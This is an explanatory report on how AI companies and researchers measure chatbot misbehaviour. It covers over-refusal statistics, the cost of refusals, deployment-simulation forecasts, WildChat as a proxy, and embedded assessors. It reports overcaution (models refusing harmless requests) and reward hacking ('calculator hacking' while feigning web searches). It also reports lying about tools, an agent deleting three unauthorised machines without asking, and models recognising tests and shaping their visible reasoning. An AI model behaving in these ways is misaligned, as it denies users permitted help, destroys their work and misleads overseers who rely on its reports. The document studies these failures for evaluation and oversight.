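| High score | 1% | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.200% | 0.018 points |
| Low score | 99% | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) | 0.050% | 0.050 points |
| Total | 100% | — | 0.25% | 0.053 points |

The total is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 0.25%. The standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the low-score group contributes almost 90% of the variance. The single bad conversation in that group makes up a fifth of the estimated total.

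A simple random sample of 2,500 conversations would have a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, and the team would need about 9,000 labels to match the stratified result. But the usual interval of 0.15% to 0.35% is too low at both ends. The high-score group alone contributes about 0.2%, and one event in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.28% in the low-score group, which would bring the total to almost 0.5%.

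Moving labels from one group to the other would hardly help. The most efficient division gives each group labels in proportion to

W × √(p(1 − p))

where W is the group's share of traffic and p is its rate. That would mean about 380 labels for the high-score group and 2,120 for the other, which is close to what the team already did. To get a much better estimate, it needs more labels from the low-score group or a classifier that leaves fewer bad cases in it. If a judge supplies the labels, the team should also correct for its errors in each group separately.

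### Refusal rates on real prompts

Reflection ran 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on 100,000 prompts from the public WildChat-4.8M dataset. It kept only single-turn English conversations and removed exact duplicates and prompts of more than 5,000 words. Refusal rates ranged from 1.7% for two DeepSeek models to 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, with Beam at 2.3%. When pivots are counted along with refusals, Muse Glimmer has the highest rate, at 5.2%.

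Reflection presents these figures as over-refusal, but nobody labelled the requests. It notes that some harmful requests may remain in the filtered public release, so a refusal rate of zero would not be the goal. Removing exact duplicates from WildChat can also leave prompts that share a template, so a model that refuses one common template could look much stricter than it is.

Beam's results on Reflection's own safety tests show how much the choice of prompts matters. Beam failed to comply with 18.5% of the harmless requests about sensitive subjects that people wrote for these tests, compared with the 3.4% of WildChat prompts it refused or pivoted on. Within the written requests, it failed on 12.3% of the clearly harmless ones and 29.2% of the permissible but borderline ones. Its under-refusal rate on the same safety tests was 11.1%, under a strict rule that counts safe partial answers as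 errors.

Older models refused more often in public logs. *RAW* reports that Llama 2 13B refused in 21.8% of its replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and GPT-4 in 8.0%. In a general sample of WildChat, the rate was 4.2% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The two sites attracted different users, so these figures don't show how much of the decline came from the models.

Filters that look for a narrow kind of danger stop far fewer requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final jailbreak defence with three other designs:

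| System | Production queries flagged |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Final system, which first reads the model's internal activity | 0.050% |

The team set the thresholds of the systems in the first two rows to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Both systems flagged a smaller share of Anthropic's traffic, and the two shares differed, so a threshold set on public data gives only a rough idea of what users will experience.

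Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the paper counts every flagged query, and some may have been harmful, so the figure is an upper limit on false alarms. The drop is also uncertain, because Anthropic said when it introduced the original system that the rise in refusals on Claude.ai was not statistically significant. The final system flags about a third fewer queries than the older design in the table.

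System cards from 2026 report low over-refusal on the companies' own tests. Anthropic gives a rate of 0.06% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also describes over-refusal by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as very low on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results can both be true because the tests cover different subjects and the safeguards around a model can block requests the model would answer. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says the model's classifiers will still block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

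### What a refusal costs

Companies also want to know whether refusals drive users away. Comparing users who were refused with those who weren't is misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Randomly answering some dangerous requests to measure the effect would be unethical.

*RAW* uses the randomness in the models instead. A chatbot usually picks each word partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. For example, ten conversations in WildChat open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once.

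The study asks whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. It estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the model refused, Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 otherwise, Y(0) is the same after an answer, and E is the average. Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done after an answer, so the method estimates it from similar prompts that the model did answer. It adjusts for the content of the prompt and its moderation score, and gives more weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse. For one of the nine refusals above, it predicted a 29% chance that the user would have continued after an answer.

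The study covers 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and includes only prompts with some sign of risk. Four models appear in two samples each, making 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models, including Koala-13B, whose raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

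The estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both refusals and users' decisions to continue. That assumption is more plausible for WildChat, where nearly all conversations used the same randomness setting, than for LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users could change the setting and the logs don't record it. The method also works poorly for very strict models. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers.

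Results for one model don't transfer from one group of users to another. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered continuation by 7.6 points in general WildChat traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts. Repeat users also make the results less certain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to increase continuation by 8.2 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 if conversations are treated as independent. Grouping conversations by user widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2.

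The GPT-3.5 Turbo result also shows why continued use is a poor measure of whether a refusal was right. A language model classified the messages users sent after refusals across the 13 combinations. Users repeated or reworded the request in 58% of the non-empty messages, and tried a jailbreak or escalated in another 20%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, often with the content it had just refused to produce.

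If the man who wants his former partner's address gives up when the model declines, *RAW* would count this correct refusal as a loss. It would also count the landlady as a user who stayed if she pasted her threatening letter again after a wrong refusal. A company that wants to know how over-refusal affects whether users stay should first have reviewers label the requests, then apply the method only to those its policy allows.

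## Replaying past conversations through a new model before release

A refusal rate measured on production traffic describes a model already in use. Before releasing a new model, a company can estimate how it will behave by having it write the next reply in conversations from an earlier deployment. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It described a first version in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues published a full test in June 2026.

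### The five steps

Engineers start by sampling user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message. Long conversations are more likely to be in the sample because they contain more messages.

The new model then writes one reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to the real product's. The earlier replies in the prefix are still the old model's.

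Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company doesn't yet track. In the fourth step, the team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader for each kind. A grader is a set of written instructions for an LLM judge, and freezing it keeps the team from changing a definition later to fit the outcome. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.

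If the company releases the model, it runs the same graders on real traffic to check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

In a related practice, Anthropic tested its jailbreak classifiers on live traffic before letting them block anything. Deployment simulation differs in that it tests a new chatbot rather than a filter, and uses past conversations instead of current ones.

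### The data and the rival forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Graders running on GPT-5 looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content and sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results.

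Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes no change, so that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last one. The other uses scores on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the hard prompts that earlier models handled badly. To turn a score into a forecast, the team fitted a line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

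The team had only three earlier models to fit α and β, so the line's predictions can be far off. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The hard prompts also cover only nine of the 20 categories.

### Predicting rises and falls

The comparison covers nine categories across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%).

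The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases. Three of the five were about extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

Developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot, so a more useful measure is how often a predicted large change comes true. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in ten of those 12, but only seven of the rates changed by that much. A predicted sharp rise is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a less reliable estimate of how large the problem will be.

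### Calculator hacking and the size of the errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, behaviour that scores well in training without serving its purpose.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues measure such errors as a factor:

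error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

Here the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast was also wrong about the direction of change, because it was for a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, and the rate increased.

This measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike and makes rare and common behaviours comparable. For instance, the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by 195 cases per 100,000 replies, but only by a factor of 2.5. The table gives the rates per 100,000 for some of the best and worst forecasts.

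| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
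| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The method did best at forecasting lying about tools. The rate of this behaviour more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others and almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

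The same graders count cases for both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If a grader missed half of all cases before and after release, the forecast could look perfect even though both rates were half the true rate.

### The preregistered tests

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, the team preregistered its forecasts by filing its predictions and statistical tests. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

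The tests score each forecast by how surprising it makes the result:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of replies checked and K the number in which the grader found the behaviour. A lower score is better. The team averaged the difference in scores across the categories and calculated how often a result at least as favourable would arise by chance if neither method were better. That probability is the p-value.

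After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its inputs, both of which had made the simulation look better. It had miscalculated the hard-prompt forecasts and had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat no change | p | Categories where simulation beat hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
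| 20 April, improved simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation's forecasts were not better than the assumption of no change at any stage. Their final advantage over the hard prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The only forecasts made entirely before release were not clearly better than those from the hard prompts or the assumption of no change.

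A few common behaviours largely determine how the simulation compares with assuming no change. The simulation did better mainly on lying about tools, but it lost about as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit, and without it the two methods would have been nearly level.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in eight of 11 categories, compared with three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way gives the simulation an advantage, though, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11.

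A third prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate above about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies should contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The audit of real traffic found no new kind. The prediction assumes that the audit notices any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times.

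The evidence for this assumption is one retrospective success. When the team ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, the only new misalignment OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. Replay can elicit this failure even from old conversations that do not contain it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when it answered WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. However, the behavior was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would catch rarer failures.

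### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed since the old deployment. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations after release. If P is the actual rate, S the rate when the model replays its own conversations, and F the forecast from the older ones, then

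P / F = (P / S) × (S / F)

P / S measures the error from the unfaithful environment, because the model and the conversations are the same in both rates. S / F measures the error from the change in conversations. With hypothetical rates of P = 30, S = 10 and F = 5, the environment contributes a factor of 3 and the change in conversations a factor of 2, so the total error, P / F, is a factor of 6. The two errors can also partly cancel. If F were 20, the total error would be only a factor of 1.5, and the forecast would look more accurate than the simulation behind it.

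For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company has more control over its own software than over what users will ask in the future.

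Using more recent conversations might reduce the remaining error. The latest prefixes in the GPT-5.4 forecast were from 31 January, more than a month before the release. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller environment errors. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through it gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the disallowed content errors, but not several of the misaligned behaviour errors.

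The card also compares simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family. Both models answered conversations from the same deployment, so flaws in the environment that affect both should partly cancel out. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that calculator hacking would not occur. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for testing about 20 categories, so chance alone could produce around two apparent changes.

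The card does not report how accurate the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 were, because OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with production rates. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only release for which the company had published both a blind forecast and its outcome.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services, and the company can rarely restore everything to its earlier state. It also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might delete data or leak secrets.

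OpenAI instead has another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, the simulator writes what the tool would have returned. It has four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result and a temporary service failure can happen again
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside access
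- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge running on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

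This result shows only that GPT-5.4, as the judge, could not tell simulated continuations from real ones. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and OpenAI tuned the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. In the test for the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time, so newer simulations still contained some clues that they were simulated.

Forecasting depends more on whether the simulation produces the right rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates were similar to the real ones, roughly within the margins of error.

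Real use also gave some support to a later forecast. OpenAI rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' sessions showed an increase of similar size. In one session, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. The forecast was easier to get right, though, because some of its prefixes came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

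OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Because these counts are small, the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, although most other kinds declined.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models often recognise evaluations and may behave better in them than in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already affected alignment test results. Replays should be harder to recognise as tests because real users wrote the prompts.

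Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Another looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

| Source | Detector says "evaluation" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
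|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The replays resemble real traffic on all three measures. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real traffic mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. In the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can also make a model suspect a test. Real sessions may contain more of these surprises than simple replays do, which would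 explain the slightly lower rates in the replays.

This experiment was easier than an actual forecast in one respect, because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations and the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model has to continue another model's conversation and might detect the difference in style.

Evaluation awareness is a greater concern in the GPT-6 Astra replays. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have received fewer flags partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. However, this check only excludes tasks in which the models wrote down their suspicion, and OpenAI also found that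 Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

### What a replay cannot forecast

Each replay stops after one reply. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a single reply can't show how users would respond to the new model. For example, a lonely user might come to rely on a warmer chatbot over several weeks, but the replay would contain only the first warm message.

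The forecasts also apply only to the kinds of traffic in the sample. The ChatGPT study left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees, API use and all conversations with attached files. If a new model tended to misread uploaded medical letters, the simulation would not detect it.

Several graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a claim as fabricated if the model states it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false. A model that stopped writing down such thoughts would seem to have improved.

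Measuring rare failures requires enormous samples. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in stratified sampling of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Such methods help only if the old conversation contains some sign of the danger.

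A larger sample of old conversations doesn't help predict failures involving abilities the old model lacked, because those conversations seldom call for them. The forecasts so far cover successive models that people used in broadly similar ways. If a new version could manage a user's bank account, developers would have to write tests for that ability and have red-teamers attack it before release.

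## What researchers outside the AI companies can learn without the logs

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it had conversations from before and after the model's release. Researchers elsewhere have neither set, but they can test released models on public chats. In June 2026, OpenAI published a first measure of how much accuracy they lose by using public chats instead.

### Who holds what

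| Material | Inside the company | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Everything its privacy and retention rules let it keep | Old or self-selected chats, such as WildChat and ShareChat |
| Reasoning traces | Complete | Usually a summary or nothing, except for open-weight models |
| Flags and user reports | Classifier scores, reviewers' decisions, bans | Totals and selected cases |
| Account histories | Linked over months | Mostly missing, or a hashed IP address |
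| Models | Unreleased versions and training checkpoints | Released versions, mostly through paid access |
| Usage statistics | Any breakdown that staff choose to run | Published summaries |

A researcher with public prompts and paid access to the models can show that a fault exists, or that one model refuses more often than another on the same requests. Claims about real use are much harder to check. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI reported 65% fewer bad replies about suicide and self-harm in production traffic. An outsider can send messages about suicide to the current model and grade its replies, but checking the 65% figure would require random samples of real conversations from before and after the change.

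Outsiders also can't measure what a company's classifier misses, because that requires reading conversations the classifier didn't flag. Without account histories, they can't study whether people come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or count how many users a company bans by mistake.

### WildChat as a substitute

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether an outsider could forecast a model's faults from WildChat, a dataset of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the resulting rates with those in ChatGPT traffic, which no outsider could have done.

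Williams and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat forecasts were off from the production rate by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. With an error of 2.44, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could mean an actual rate of about 4 or about 24. Choosing between two models by their WildChat rates identified the better one 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

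Six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had raw errors about 37 times those in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because Sheahan and Carroll also report a mean error of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. WildChat's chatbots had no tools, so its conversations seldom involve agent work. The true rates came from ChatGPT, where people use agents much less than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so WildChat may be an even poorer guide to coding agents.

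The researchers also repeated the grading without showing the judge the model's reasoning, since outsiders rarely see it. Across five models, the mean error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a judge has little evidence that a confident reply conceals uncertainty.

The paper by Williams and colleagues gives lower figures for the same comparison, 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. Chance could explain the difference between those two figures. The paper covers three models, and the blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds o3 and GPT-5. If each model counts equally, the errors for those two must have averaged more than 5. WildChat therefore seems to work much better for some models than for others, even within one company.

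An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than these figures suggest. OpenAI generated the replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, but a researcher with paid access gets the model without ChatGPT's system prompt or some of its filters. OpenAI also used its own judge for both the forecasts and the production rates, which can hide the judge's mistakes. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well, because its users were talking to OpenAI's models.

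### Ranking models from four companies

Companies can't exchange private logs, but they can all run their models on the same public prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, because the companies disagree about what a model should allow.

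The researchers compared the resulting order with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long synthetic conversations to draw out behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets, though the researchers had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Their rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order.

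Such close agreement is surprising, since the WildChat prompts were mostly everyday requests. About 67% of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a model's general tendency to behave safely, which also shows when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case both tests mostly measure a model's general quality.

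The sample size favours the second explanation, at least for the WildChat scores. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, about 4 to 110 of every 100,000 replies contained disallowed content, depending on the category. A sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 11 cases of the most common category and probably none of the rarest, so a model's score must depend mostly on more ordinary faults. The trends over time were also similar with both methods, and some of the agreement may arise because newer models do better on both.

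For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers also ranked OpenAI's models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates. The average rank correlation was only 0.57. This comparison covers five models from one company, which are harder to rank than 11 models from several. But it is more relevant to how models behave in use, because Petri's scores are not a record of real use either.

OpenAI's judge may also favour OpenAI's models. It wasn't given the name of the model that wrote each reply, but its criteria for a good reply may be similar to theirs. Using o3 as the judge instead changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but this is weak reassurance because o3 is also an OpenAI model. Judges from the other three companies would be a better check, and outside researchers could run that test themselves.

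### Routes to better access

| Route | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Rates and trends that the company chose to measure | Nobody outside can relabel the conversations |
| Queries run by the company | Answers to the researchers' own questions | Researchers can't read the conversations |
| Donated conversations | Full text, possibly over months, with the user's account of the outcome | Donors differ from other users |
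| Public datasets with tool use | Conversations and tool calls that anyone can reanalyse | Mostly coding so far |
| Embedded assessors | Internal models, reasoning traces and some staff | Narrow scope and redacted reports |
| Researcher-access laws | Data that a company might not offer | Only certain services and risks |
| Court orders | Large samples of logs | Only for use in the lawsuit |

Outside researchers can learn more from queries a company runs for them than from published aggregates, because they choose the question. But Anthropic's pilot showed that it is hard to check whether a question works without reading the conversations. A company could reduce this problem by also running each query on a few hundred recent conversations whose users have agreed to let researchers read them.

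Donated conversations can show how one person's use changes over time, which WildChat rarely can. ChatGPT users can download their history, so a study could ask them for the file and a note on how things turned out. But recruiting more donors doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to donate. Suppose 1% of users have had a conversation about suicide, and 5% of those users donate, while 10% of other users do. Only about 0.5% of donors will have had such a conversation, whether the study has 1,000 donors or a million.

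Public datasets with tool use come mainly from developers who publish their coding sessions. Nothing comparable exists for agents that handle people's email or shopping, and those sessions would contain far more personal data. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to check open datasets against their private traffic. A company would only have to publish the size of the errors for outsiders to know which of their results to trust.

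### Assessors inside the companies

Outside groups have tested unreleased models for years. OpenAI has supported such tests since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to those models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

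Embedded assessors work inside the company they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in categories set in advance, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

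This kind of access can change an assessor's conclusions. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

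The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee asked about the redacted material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

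In November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for each:

| Group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
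| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars them from publishing results about models that it uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

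Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

These terms drew criticism because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She also objects that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards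 for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Nightingale's researchers think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

For questions about ordinary users, what the assessments cover matters more than whether assessors have access to Slack. OpenAI says the first round focuses on models during training and internal use, so researchers will learn little from it about how often ChatGPT mishandles a conversation with a distressed teenager. A later round could let assessors draw their own random sample of production traffic and label it without seeing the company's labels. If they read 1,000 conversations that OpenAI's judge had passed and found no bad ones, then probably fewer than 0.3% of all the conversations the judge passes are bad.

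### Laws and court orders

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets.

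Lawmakers wrote the act with social networks and search engines in mind, and it fits chatbots poorly. ChatGPT's search feature passed the user threshold in 2025 by OpenAI's count, but a designation that covered only search might leave out most conversations. Researchers also can't use the duty to get data that a company has already deleted.

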